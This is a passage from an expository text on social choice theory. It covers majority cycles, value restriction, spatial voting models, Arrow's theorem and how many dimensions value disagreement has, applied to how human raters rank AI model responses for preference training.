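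These shares count rankings rather than raters, and a million raters could all hold rankings from a set of 224. But that would need an explanation, since some raters with unrelated tastes would soon hold rankings outside the set. The table also shows that replacing a shared axis with a more flexible restriction gains little. At eight responses the largest set is less than twice the size of the single-peaked one, and at ten the largest known set is a little over twice the size. The restriction is much easier to meet with fewer responses, since four responses allow up to nine of the 24 rankings.

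Size is also a poor guide to how well a set would suit actual raters. In the largest set for eight responses, only four responses can come first in any rater's ranking, and no two raters can hold opposite rankings. The smaller set of single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis allows any response to be someone's favourite, and raters at the two ends of the axis can rank everything in opposite orders. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Hervé Raynaud that, for any number of alternatives from four upwards, some sets of just four rankings cannot take another ranking without allowing a cycle.

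In the largest set, the eight responses can be numbered so that in 54 of the 56 triples, either the lowest-numbered response is never worst or the highest-numbered is never best. Leedham-Green and colleagues compare this to seeding in a tournament, but it is hard to see why people comparing texts would follow such a scheme. The political scientist Richard Niemi had already complained, in *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality* (1969), that conditions more general than single-peakedness lack a meaningful interpretation. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied how to rank AI models on several performance measures at once. They set Sen's condition aside for a similar reason and kept single-peakedness and group-separability, whose meaning is clearer.

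This is a fair objection to using value restriction as a prediction. A shared scale or a shared series of questions gives a reason to expect orderly rankings before anyone collects them, but a separate rule for every triple doesn't. The objection is weaker once the rankings have been collected, because anyone can then check each triple for a complete rotation.

### Counting the raters who hold each ranking

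Value restriction depends only on which rankings occur, but whether there is a majority cycle can also depend on how many raters hold each one. Suppose 60 of 101 raters rank the responses A, B, C, while 20 rank them B, C, A and 21 rank them C, A, B. All three rotations are present, so the profile is not value-restricted. But the first group is a majority on its own, so the majority ranking is A, B, C.

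Value restriction, like the narrower conditions, is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a given profile to have a transitive majority. The "if and only if" in Sen and Pattanaik's theorem applies to a list of permitted rankings and every odd-sized group that could be drawn from it. Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, also note a gap between Sen's condition and the exact condition for avoiding cycles.

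When only the three rotations occur and the number of raters is odd, there is a cycle exactly when no ranking has a majority. Mishra's example, with groups of 30, 45 and 25 percent of raters, has a cycle for this reason, and the cycle would disappear if the largest group grew to 51 percent. In *Partial single-peakedness*, Feld and Grofman (1986) handle profiles that also contain other rankings by cancelling opposite ones. A rater with A, B, C and a rater with C, B, A vote against each other on every pair, so removing both leaves every margin unchanged. The six possible rankings of three responses form three pairs of opposites, and after cancelling, at most one ranking from each pair is left.

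| Opposite rankings | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C against C, B, A | 25 to 15 | 25 to 15 | 25 to 15 |
| A, C, B against B, C, A | 20 to 14 | 14 to 20 | 14 to 20 |
| B, A, C against C, A, B | 15 to 12 | 12 to 15 | 11 to 16 |
| Left after cancelling | 10 with A, B, C; 6 with A, C, B; 3 with B, A, C | 10 with A, B, C; 6 with B, C, A; 3 with C, A, B | 10 with A, B, C; 6 with B, C, A; 5 with C, A, B |
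| Majority relation | A, B, C | A, B, C | Cycle |

All six rankings occur in every pool, so none of the pools is value-restricted. In pool 1, none of the 19 raters left after cancelling opposite rankings ranks A worst. This remainder is value-restricted, so the majority relation must be transitive. In pool 2, the remainder consists of the three rotations, but the ten raters with A, B, C outnumber the other nine, so theirs is the majority ranking. Pool 3 is the same as pool 2 except that one rater has switched from B, A, C to C, A, B. The ten raters with A, B, C are now outnumbered by eleven others, and C beats A by 51 to 50, which completes a cycle.

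In *Choosing subsets*, Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) call the condition that pool 1 meets "net value restriction" and the condition that pool 2 meets a "net preference majority". For strict rankings, strict majorities are transitive if and only if every set of three responses meets at least one of these conditions. Feld and Grofman had already proved nearly the same result but overlooked some cases with ties, which cannot arise when the number of raters is odd. If raters can call two responses equally good, neither condition is necessary in general.

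For a developer, net value restriction is more useful as an explanation than as a test. The number of raters left with A, B, C after cancelling opposite rankings is half the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. A developer who knows the leads can therefore calculate the remainders, but can also check the leads directly for a cycle. The cancelling explains why a pool that contains every possible ranking may still have a consistent majority. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, examined four sets of survey data from the American National Election Studies and found transitive majorities in all four, although each data set violated Sen's condition.

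### When most raters share an axis

In 1969 Niemi asked what happens if most voters, but not all, judge the alternatives on the same axis. He calculated the chance of a cycle among voters who were equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three alternatives. In a group of three voters, the chance is zero if all three share an axis and 25 percent if only two do, which matches the earlier count of 12 cycles in 48 profiles. In larger groups, cycles become rarer as the share of voters on a common axis rises. For a fixed share above two thirds, the probability of a transitive majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

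Feld and Grofman's cancelling explains this. Suppose 1,000 raters rank three responses that lie on an axis in the order A, B, C. Of these raters, 800 have single-peaked rankings, divided equally among the four possible ones. The other 200 rank B last, and half of them prefer A to C.

| Ranking | Raters | Opposite ranking | Raters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 200 | C, B, A | 200 | none |
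| B, A, C | 200 | C, A, B | 100 | 100 with B, A, C |
| B, C, A | 200 | A, C, B | 100 | 100 with B, C, A |

The raters who rank B last cancel only half of the raters with the opposite rankings, and everyone left ranks B first, so B beats each of the others by 600 to 400. A real group would be less evenly split, but chance differences matter less as the group grows. If the raters who fit the axis and those who don't are each spread evenly over their possible rankings, B keeps an advantage as long as more than two thirds of all raters fit.

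With three responses, two thirds is also the lowest possible share of raters whose rankings are single-peaked on the best shared axis. At least one response is ranked last by no more than a third of the raters, and putting it in the middle of the axis makes all the other raters' rankings single-peaked. So a finding that 70 percent of raters share an axis over three responses would show almost no agreement. The guaranteed share falls to one third for four responses and 13 percent for five, so the same 70 percent would show much more agreement in those cases.

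Niemi's result depends on the exceptions disagreeing with one another. In the pool of 101 raters used to prove Sen and Pattanaik's theorem, 100 had single-peaked rankings on the axis A, B, C, and the last rater still created a cycle. That example had the thinnest possible margins, but the exceptions among real raters may well lean one way. For instance, people who dislike hedged answers might mostly want full instructions and rank a refusal second. Few raters with the same dislike would put the refusal first, so they would not offset the larger group. Whether there is a cycle therefore depends on what the exceptions prefer as well as on the share of raters who fit the axis.

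Feld and Grofman point out that if most people's rankings are effectively random and largely cancel out, a small group with consistent views will usually determine the majority ranking. If 10,000 raters choose between two responses by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of one response's lead over the other is 100 votes. If another 300 raters all prefer the same response, it will win more than 99 percent of the time. The resulting majority order may be transitive while reflecting the opinions of only about 3 percent of the pool.

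Even when a population has a consistent majority ranking, a small panel may get it wrong. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, repeatedly drew random samples from election surveys in Germany, France and the United States, each covering three parties or candidates. Samples of 20 from a 1996 American survey produced cycles less than 1 percent of the time but recovered the full survey's majority ranking only 58 percent of the time. Samples of three from a 1976 German survey produced cycles 2 percent of the time and had the same winner as the full survey only 46 percent of the time. In all the surveys, a wrong majority ranking was more likely than a cycle.

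For a developer who collects a few judgments per prompt, sampling error may therefore be a bigger problem than cycles. However, voters usually know the main parties and candidates well. According to the same study, the few cycles that researchers have observed in elections tend to involve low-ranked alternatives that voters can't easily tell apart. Raters who compare several similar responses from one model may often have the same difficulty.

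## What changes with two or more dimensions

One scale is unlikely to capture everything raters disagree about, but two or three might. Political scientists often place voters on a small number of dimensions, such as one for economic and one for social issues, and a similar map might describe people who rate model responses. One dimension is enough to prevent cycles, but a cycle of three can occur with just two dimensions. For some pools of raters, though, majority voting works with any number of dimensions.

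Miller's *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (2014) sets out the standard model. Each response is a point in a space, and each rater has a favourite position, called an ideal point. A rater prefers whichever of two responses is nearer to that point. Economists call such preferences Euclidean. On a line, they are single-peaked, and distance also determines which of two responses on opposite sides of the ideal point a rater prefers. Elkind and colleagues note that Euclidean preferences on a line are also single-crossing, so majority voting has two separate guarantees there.

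### A cycle in the plane

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two common painkillers together. A response's horizontal coordinate measures how directly it answers, from cautious on the left to forthcoming on the right. Its vertical coordinate measures how much detail it gives. Response A, at (−0.34, 0.94), is long and slightly cautious. Response B, at (−0.64, −0.77), briefly tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Response C, at (0.98, −0.17), is a direct answer of medium length. Three raters have the following distances to the three responses.

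| Rater and ideal point | To A | To B | To C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, (0, 1) | 0.35 | 1.88 | 1.53 | A, C, B |
| Rater 2, (−0.87, −0.5) | 1.53 | 0.35 | 1.88 | B, A, C |
| Rater 3, (0.87, −0.5) | 1.88 | 1.53 | 0.35 | C, B, A |

A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by two votes to one.

The majority ranking would be A, B, C if the raters judged only directness and B, C, A if they judged only detail, so neither dimension alone produces a cycle. The cycle appears because each rater combines the two dimensions, and different pairs of raters agree for different reasons.

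The example does not depend on an unlucky choice of responses either. For any three responses that do not lie on one line, each pair has a line of points equally far from both. These three lines meet at a single point and cut the plane into six regions, and the raters in each region hold a different one of the six possible rankings. A plane therefore excludes no ranking of three responses. On a line, the three midpoints between pairs of responses create only four regions, so only four rankings are possible.

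### Why a good fit proves little

With enough dimensions, a distance model can fit any set of rankings. *Euclidean preferences* (Bogomolnaia and Laslier, 2004) shows that when n raters rank m responses, n dimensions or m − 1 dimensions, whichever is smaller, are always enough. The m − 1 dimensions are enough because the responses can be placed at the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional equivalent, where every possible ranking has its own region.

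Using n dimensions is enough because each of the n raters can have their own axis, with the responses arranged along it in the order that rater ranks them. The rater's ideal point sits very far out on this axis, beyond their favourite response. At that distance, differences along the rater's own axis outweigh differences along the others, so the responses the rater ranks higher are closer to the ideal point. The resulting map reproduces every ranking exactly, but it contains no information beyond the rankings.

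Smaller maps can be just as uninformative. According to *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2022), a plane can represent any three raters' rankings of up to six responses. Such a panel could disagree in any way, even producing a majority cycle, and a two-dimensional map would still fit its preferences perfectly. The same caution applies to latent-factor models, which describe raters' choices with a few hidden dimensions.

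A distance model becomes more informative as raters and responses increase. Bogomolnaia and Laslier's standard example of a profile that does not fit is an extended Condorcet cycle. If four raters rank four responses A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C, no plane can hold them. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) raises the question of whether such profiles are just pathological cases. For random rankings from a large pool they are not, because a plane leaves room for only a small share of the possible rankings. If m responses have fixed positions in a plane, the lines of equal distance cut it into at most

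1 + C(m, 2) + 2·C(m, 3) + 3·C(m, 4)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of m.

| Responses | All rankings | Most on a line | Most in a plane | Largest set without cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 46 | 20 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 29 | 351 | 224 |

With eight responses, a plane excludes more than 99 percent of all rankings. Finding that a large pool of raters met this restriction would be a real discovery. But preventing cycles depends on which rankings are excluded, and the remaining ones still include all six orders of any three responses that are not on a single line, so cycles can still occur.

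Low-dimensional distance models can also fail empirical tests. *Euclidean revealed preferences* (2013) reports a formal test that strongly rejected the spatial model in each of three US national elections. The study then added a "valence" dimension, a quality that voters value in a candidate whatever their own position, and estimated how much voters would have to differ for the model to fit. Response quality might play the same role for raters, since a badly written answer can lose to a good one that is further from a rater's ideal point.

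### When one response beats all the others

Majority voting sometimes works in a plane, under a condition Charles Plott found in 1967. Suppose there is an odd number of raters, and at most one of them has an ideal point at position M. Then M is unbeaten if and only if one rater's ideal point is at M and the others can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from M.

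One direction has a short proof. Suppose the rater at M is nearer to response X than to response Y. A straight line separates the points nearer to X from those nearer to Y, and M is on X's side. If two raters lie in opposite directions from M, at least one of them must also be on X's side, because if both were on the other side, M would be there too, since it lies between them. X therefore gets the vote of the rater at M and at least one vote from every pair, which is a majority. This holds for any two responses, so the majority ranking is the same as the central rater's and is transitive. Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich proved this in 1972.

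The two raters in a pair needn't be equally far from M. With five raters at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −1), the response at (0, 0) beats every other response. But if the rater at (0, 3) moves sideways to (1, 3), a response at (0.2, −0.04) beats the one at (0, 0) by 3 to 2. If the rater made a smaller sideways move, a response closer to (0, 0) would still beat the one there.

*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) illustrates an exception to Plott's condition. If several raters share the central ideal point, the others need not balance exactly. In the painkiller example, adding two raters at (0, 0) to the original three makes (0, 0) unbeatable, because any rival then gets at most two of the five votes. An exact balance among raters with different ideal points is still very unlikely.

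McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if preferences are Euclidean and no response is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other. In the painkiller example, such a chain can start with a response at (0, 0), which is about equally far from all three raters, and each new response then competes with the last winner.

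| Response | Distance from rater 1 | From rater 2 | From rater 3 | Raters who prefer it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| (0, −0.95) | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 and 3 |
| (1.65, 0) | 1.93 | 2.57 | 0.93 | 1 and 3 |
| (−1.65, 1.9) | 1.88 | 2.52 | 3.48 | 1 and 2 |

After three votes, the group has chosen a response that every rater likes less than the one it started with. Each vote uses the line through two raters' ideal points. Each of these points is equally far from the current response and its mirror image across the line, so both raters prefer a new response just short of the mirror image to the current one. Repeating such votes can move the group's choice any distance from the raters' ideal points.

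McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result beyond distance models. The extended result requires only that raters have continuous preferences and that no two raters' preferences coincide in any small region. Someone who knows all the raters' preferences and chooses the order of the votes could therefore steer the group to virtually any outcome.

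### How far the chaos goes

Miller thinks political scientists overstate McKelvey's theorem when they summarise it as "anything can happen". The reason involves median lines, which are lines with no more than half the raters' ideal points on either side. If some response is unbeaten, every median line passes through it. Otherwise the median lines do not all meet at one point, and the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them, measures how far they are from doing so.

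If the yolk has radius r, a response beats every other response that is more than 2r further from the yolk's centre. Each vote in a chain can therefore move the group outward by at most 2r. The yolk in the painkiller example has a radius of 0.5, half the distance from the centre to any rater, so three votes were enough to reach a bad response. With a small yolk, moving the group equally far outward would take many votes, and the winning responses would jump back and forth across the space. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude that agenda control gets harder as the yolk shrinks, and that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre than away from it.

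So if the candidate responses' distances from the centre all differ from one another by more than 2r, the majority ranking runs from nearest to furthest. A cycle requires responses at about the same distance from the centre. A, B and C were all within 0.01 of distance 1, which is why such a simple arrangement of raters could produce a cycle.

The yolk also tends to be small in a large pool whose ideal points are roughly symmetric around a centre. For 1,000 raters drawn from a circular normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a median line in any direction typically passes about 0.04 from the centre. But a large pool doesn't guarantee a small yolk. If 1,000 raters share each of the three ideal points in the painkiller example, the yolk is the same size as before, and the cycle has majorities of 2,000 to 1,000.

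### Raters who weigh the same attributes

Some preferences over two dimensions don't involve an ideal point. As the earlier example of helpfulness and risk showed, raters have single-crossing preferences if they agree on each response's attributes and differ only in how they weigh them. The same holds if each rater gives helpfulness the weight 1 − t and harmlessness the weight t, where t lies between 0 and 1. The difference between two responses' scores is then linear in t and changes sign at most once, so the majority agrees with the rater who has the median t.

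This case has two attributes but only one dimension of disagreement, since t fixes both weights. By contrast, the ideal points in the painkiller example could vary in two independent ways. Counting the attributes on which responses differ can therefore mislead us about how complex the raters' disagreements are.

The argument assumes that all raters want more of both attributes, but some raters want less directness and detail. Suppose the three raters in the painkiller example use their coordinates as weights, so that rater 2, at (−0.87, −0.5), subtracts points for both. The weighted sums give the same three rankings as the distances did, and so the same cycle.

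It also assumes that each rater trades one attribute for the other at a constant rate. Three hypothetical responses have scores for helpfulness (h) and safety (s). A is very safe but useless (h = 0, s = 4), B is mediocre on both (h = 1.5, s = 1.5), and C is very helpful but unsafe (h = 4, s = 0).

| Rater | Rule for scoring | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts safety first | s + 0.1h | 4 | 1.65 | 0.4 | A, B, C |
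| Judges by the weaker attribute | smaller of h and s, plus 0.1h | 0 | 1.65 | 0.4 | B, C, A |
| Weighs both about equally | 1.1h + s | 4 | 3.15 | 4.4 | C, A, B |

All three raters want more helpfulness and more safety, and they agree on how helpful and safe each response is, but their majority preferences still form a cycle. The cycle arises because the middle rater won't give up all of one attribute for any amount of the other, which is not an unusual attitude to safety.

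With three attributes, a cycle can occur even when every rater uses constant positive weights. Suppose A scores (3, 1, 2) on helpfulness, harmlessness and clarity, B scores (2, 3, 1) and C scores (1, 2, 3). A rater who cares only about helpfulness ranks them A, B, C. One who cares only about harmlessness ranks them B, C, A, and one who cares only about clarity ranks them C, A, B. These are the rankings from the bakery example.

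The same cycle can arise when raters care about all three attributes. Each response's three scores add up to 6, so if a rater gives one attribute weight w and splits the rest evenly between the other two, their ranking follows the favoured attribute whenever w is more than a third. Three raters who each give a different attribute a weight of 0.4, and the other two 0.3 each, would therefore produce the cycle. So people who almost agree about what matters can still have cyclic majorities, at least when the responses are this evenly matched.

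### Symmetry in any number of dimensions

Whether three attributes cause trouble depends on how the raters' weights are spread. *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (Grandmont, 1978) extended the result about central raters from distances to any family of preferences in which, whenever two raters agree about a pair of responses, every rater whose weights or ideal point lies between theirs agrees too. Ideal points and constant weights both meet this condition, because a flat boundary (a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent) separates the raters who prefer X from those who prefer Y.

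Suppose the pool has a centre such that every flat boundary through it leaves half the raters on each side. If a rater at the centre would prefer X to Y, then the centre and at least half of all raters lie on X's side of the boundary between X's supporters and Y's supporters, so X wins or ties. When the raters are spread continuously around the centre, X wins outright, and the majority ranking is the one a rater at the centre would hold, however many dimensions there are.

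Any distribution that is symmetric about its centre meets this requirement. The normal distribution is the most familiar example, and it can be stretched or tilted without losing the property. If raters' weights are normally distributed with average w̄, the share who prefer X to Y is

Φ(w̄·(x − y) / s),

where x and y are the lists of attribute scores, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up, s is the standard deviation of the raters' individual leads for X over Y, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is above one half exactly when X has the higher score under the average weights.

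If the average weights are 0.4 for helpfulness, 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.3 for clarity, the three responses above score 2.1 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.9 for C. If each weight varies independently across raters with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 58 percent of raters prefer A to B, 58 percent prefer B to C and 66 percent prefer A to C. A few raters have a negative weight on some attribute, and all six rankings occur in a large pool, so value restriction fails. The majority ranking is still A, B, C, and a reward function that uses the average weights gives the same ranking.

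Average weights alone don't guarantee this. Suppose 40 percent of raters care only about helpfulness, 30 percent only about harmlessness and 30 percent only about clarity. The average weights are again 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The raters in the first pool cluster around a centre, while these form three separate groups, none of which has a majority.

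A low number of dimensions is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for majority voting to work. Majority preferences can cycle when raters' ideal points vary in only two dimensions, while a symmetric pool of raters can avoid cycles even with a hundred dimensions. A researcher who finds that two or three dimensions describe raters' disagreements still needs to know whether the raters' ideal points are distributed symmetrically around a centre.

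Real pools of raters will not be perfectly symmetric, but in a distance model approximate symmetry keeps the yolk small and confines possible cycles to responses at similar distances from the centre. Sampling error also matters most when comparing these responses. If we replaced the three painkiller raters with a large population whose ideal points followed a round normal distribution with the same overall spread, the majority ranking would be C, A, B, but every majority would be smaller than 50.3 percent. A sample of a few hundred raters could easily show a cycle that the whole population doesn't have.

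### Why other voting rules don't escape

Majority voting can produce cycles when preferences have several dimensions, so another rule might work better. Arrow's theorem doesn't settle whether one would, because it assumes a rule must handle every possible profile, and raters with ideal points or sensible trade-offs cannot produce them all. Economists have therefore asked whether Arrow's result still holds when people have only the preferences that economic models allow.

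Arrow's impossibility result usually still holds with two or more dimensions. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979), in *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, considered bundles of at least three public goods. They assumed that everyone wants more of each good and has convex tastes, which means roughly that people like balanced mixtures. They showed that every rule that respects unanimity and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives still makes one person a dictator. Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, give the result for two or more goods. If we treat attributes of responses as the goods, a rater who judges each response by its weaker attribute has convex tastes, and so does a rater who gives the attributes constant positive weights.

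The proof relies on what economists call a free triple, three alternatives that each rater may rank in any order. Arrow's theorem applies to each free triple on its own, so some rater must dictate the ranking of those three. If two free triples share two alternatives, the same rater must dictate both triples, because two raters cannot both dictate the shared pair. Linking triples in this way shows that a single rater dictates every pair on which raters may disagree. The argument does not apply to single-peaked preferences on a line, because they contain no free triples. When ideal points lie in a plane, any three responses that are not on the same line form a free triple, so overlapping triples connect every pair.

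In *An impossibility theorem for spatial models*, Border (1984) proved the impossibility for Euclidean ideal points, initially in an unbounded space. Ehlers and Storcken (2002) extended it to bounded spaces with at least two dimensions in *Arrow's Theorem in Spatial Environments*. Their version is closer to the case of model responses because rating scales have a top and a bottom. In *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, Le Breton and Weymark (2002) survey this literature and find that some form of Arrow's theorem typically holds except when alternatives lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. Bossert and Weymark also report James Redekop's result that any part of such a domain on which Arrow's conditions are compatible must be topologically small, which severely limits how diverse preferences can be.

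Bossert and Weymark also consider rules that choose the best alternatives from a set instead of ranking all of them. With Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions, Arrow's conditions for such rules are compatible if every candidate set is a solid region of the space. A rater's preferences within a solid region determine their ideal point exactly, so the condition that corresponds to independence no longer restricts the rule. But a finite list of responses is never a solid region, and a rater's preferences over it don't determine the ideal point exactly.

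Symmetry avoids the impossibility by restricting the pool as a whole rather than the preferences each rater may hold. In the theorems about economic domains, each rater may hold any permitted preference regardless of what the others prefer. A domain that includes 1,000 raters with balanced ideal points therefore also includes 1,000 raters divided into three camps, and Arrow's conditions require the rule to handle both. A developer can rely on symmetry only by giving up that requirement and checking how the actual raters' ideal points are spread.

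## How many dimensions disagreement about values has

A developer who wants to know how raters' ideal points are spread must first find out how many dimensions those points vary along. Political scientists have long studied the same question about legislators and the public. One dimension fits legislators' votes surprisingly well, although this may be due more to parties than to preferences. In most countries, describing the opinions of ordinary people takes at least two.

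### How researchers count dimensions

Most methods start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. In principal components analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the answers that varies most from person to person. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on until none is left. The "variance explained" by a component is its share of the total variation in the answers.

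The percentage of variance that the first component explains means little without the number of questions. Suppose a survey has four questions, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The total variance is 4. The first component has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so it explains 47.5 percent of the total, and the other three explain 17.5 percent each. If the answers were unrelated, every component would explain 25 percent. With 46 questions and the same correlation, the first component would explain only 32 percent, but it would explain just 2 percent if the answers were unrelated.

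Factor analysis is similar, but it splits each answer into a part that comes from a few shared traits and a part specific to the question, including random error. Ideal-point scaling uses people's choices to estimate the positions in a distance model. Researchers usually judge it by the share of choices it predicts correctly.

Adding a dimension always lets a model account for more of the data, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, list the common ones. The simplest is to keep every dimension whose variance is above 1, the variance of a single question. Others are to stop when further dimensions add little, or to compare the results with those from random data. Aldrich and colleagues conclude that researchers must ultimately use their own judgement to decide the number of dimensions.

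### A dominant component can hide a cycle

Even a component that explains nearly everything doesn't show that individual rankings are single-peaked. Suppose three raters score three responses out of ten.

| Rater | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |

Each response has an average score of 5, and the squared differences from that average add up to 60. The first component accounts for 57 of the 60, or 95 percent, and it alone reproduces every score in the table to within one point. Yet the scores give the same three rankings as the bakery example, and majority preference forms a cycle.

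The component mostly measures generosity, since rater 1 gives high scores to everything and rater 3 gives low ones. Generosity doesn't affect anyone's ranking. If we subtract each rater's average, the first component explains only 50 percent of the remaining variation and a second explains the rest.

Removing generosity solves only part of the problem. Surveys usually ask about separate issues, so a strong component shows that people's answers to different questions are correlated, whereas single-peakedness concerns how each person ranks several answers to the same question. For example, a rater who always leans towards permissive answers may still prefer a flat refusal to a vague half-answer.

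### Legislators

The best-known evidence for a single dimension comes from the United States Congress. *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1990) applied ideal-point scaling to almost every recorded vote from 1789 to 1985, about 10.4 million individual choices. The model gives each legislator an ideal point and each vote two points, one for the outcome of "yes" and one for "no". Legislators should usually vote for the outcome nearer their ideal point, and most votes for the farther outcome should come from legislators about equally far from both.

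One dimension accounted for about 80 percent of the choices. A second added about three percentage points, and in the Senate a third added only one more point. The first dimension broadly ran from left to right in the postwar period. The exceptions were mostly votes on slavery and, later, civil rights, which split the parties internally. The final Senate vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, divided South from North almost perfectly.

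These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because many votes in Congress are lopsided. A later scaling on the Voteview website correctly classified 88 percent of 15.7 million choices with two dimensions. Its published fit statistics imply that predicting every legislator would vote with the majority would have been right about two thirds of the time. The model eliminated 64 percent of the errors this method would have made, which is still a large improvement.

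Predicting single choices is also easier than predicting rankings. If a model predicts 80 percent of pairwise choices correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all three pairs among three alternatives right only 51 percent of the time. A one-dimensional model could therefore predict individual votes in a legislature well even if many members' rankings didn't fit it.

Aldrich and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether scaling can recover the true number of dimensions. They ran 3,600 simulations in which 101 legislators from two parties voted 525 times, varying the true number of dimensions and the distance between the parties. When the parties did not differ, the results resembled those from the real Senate only if the true number was between one and three. But when the parties were far enough apart on even a few dimensions, the scaling found one or two dimensions whatever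 the true number, from one to fifteen, because the division between the parties outweighed all other differences.

They address this by analysing each party separately, and for the postwar Senate they found relatively weak evidence for a small number of dimensions. So Congress may look one-dimensional because its members vote as two teams, rather than because they agree on a scale for ordering policies.

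A pool of raters with two opposed camps could look one-dimensional for the same reason. The main component would predict most comparisons between a response that one camp likes and one that the other camp likes. It would be a poor predictor of comparisons among three responses that all appeal to the same camp, and a cycle could occur among those. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) applies the warning to Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate whether explanatory notes are helpful. If a system assumes a single dimension, its output cannot show that there are more.

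### Countries, and the people in them

The argument that the public disagrees about values along only a few dimensions rests largely on the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in most of the world's countries since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's *Modernization, Cultural Change and Democracy* (2005) used ten of the survey's questions to define two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and includes questions about God, abortion and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and includes questions about economic security, homosexuality and trust in other people.

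When Inglehart and Welzel analysed national averages, the first dimension explained 46 percent of the variation and the second 25 percent, a total of 71 percent. When they analysed the answers of about 165,000 individuals to the same ten questions, the two dimensions explained 26 and 13 percent, a total of 39 percent. If the ten questions were unrelated, any two dimensions would explain 20 percent.

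Inglehart and Welzel point out that random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in national averages, and that the same two dimensions appear in both analyses. But averaging also removes real disagreement among people in the same country. Suppose a quarter of the variation in answers to each of two questions is between countries, the national averages on the two questions have a correlation of 1, and individual answers have a correlation of zero within each country. The correlation across individuals from all countries combined is then 0.25. A single dimension would describe the differences between countries perfectly, but it would not help describe disagreement among raters who all live in one country.

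How much this matters depends on how much people differ within countries, and the sources conflict on that. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, write that differences between countries "dwarf" those within them. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, find more variation within countries than between them. They placed 1.14 million people on four scales, using 1,299 questions from nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies. After they corrected for measurement error and for differences between surveys, 58 to 88 percent of the variation was within countries, depending on the scale. Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of questions, since Inglehart and Welzel built their dimensions from questions that separated national averages well.

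Critics also doubt that the World Values Survey scales measure the same thing everywhere. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, examined whether the dimensions were stable and comparable across countries, as researchers had presumed. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that a related index developed by Welzel mixed several dimensions of value and that its scale differed between countries and cultural zones.

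Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied to this kind of criticism by arguing that a scale's national averages can have strong links to other features of a society even if individuals' answers to its questions don't correlate at all. That may be a good defence of using the scales to compare societies, but it doesn't help with majority voting, which depends on the preferences of individuals.

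### Economic and cultural opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that few people have opinions that fit together on a single scale, and that those who do are mainly people who pay attention to politics. Researchers tested this mainly in the United States and a few Western European countries. Critics suspected that measurement error in individual survey questions made people look less consistent than they were.

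Ibrahim and colleagues tested both of Converse's claims much more widely, using scales that combine many questions where the surveys allow it. In each of 83 countries, they calculated the correlation between people's positions on social issues, from liberal to conservative, and on economic issues, from left to right. If everyone's opinions lay on the usual left–right line, the correlation would be close to 1. The last column below converts each correlation into the share of the variance that the first component of the two scores would explain, which would be 50 percent if the scores were unrelated.

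| Country | Correlation between social and economic positions | Explained by one component |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.70 | 85% |
| Canada | +0.46 | 73% |
| Median of 83 countries | −0.015 | 51% |
| Austria | −0.47 | 74% |

In the median country, whether someone is socially conservative predicts almost nothing about their economic views. Only 19 of the 83 countries had a correlation above 0.1 between the two. Austria is closer to one dimension than most, but social conservatives there tend to be on the economic left.

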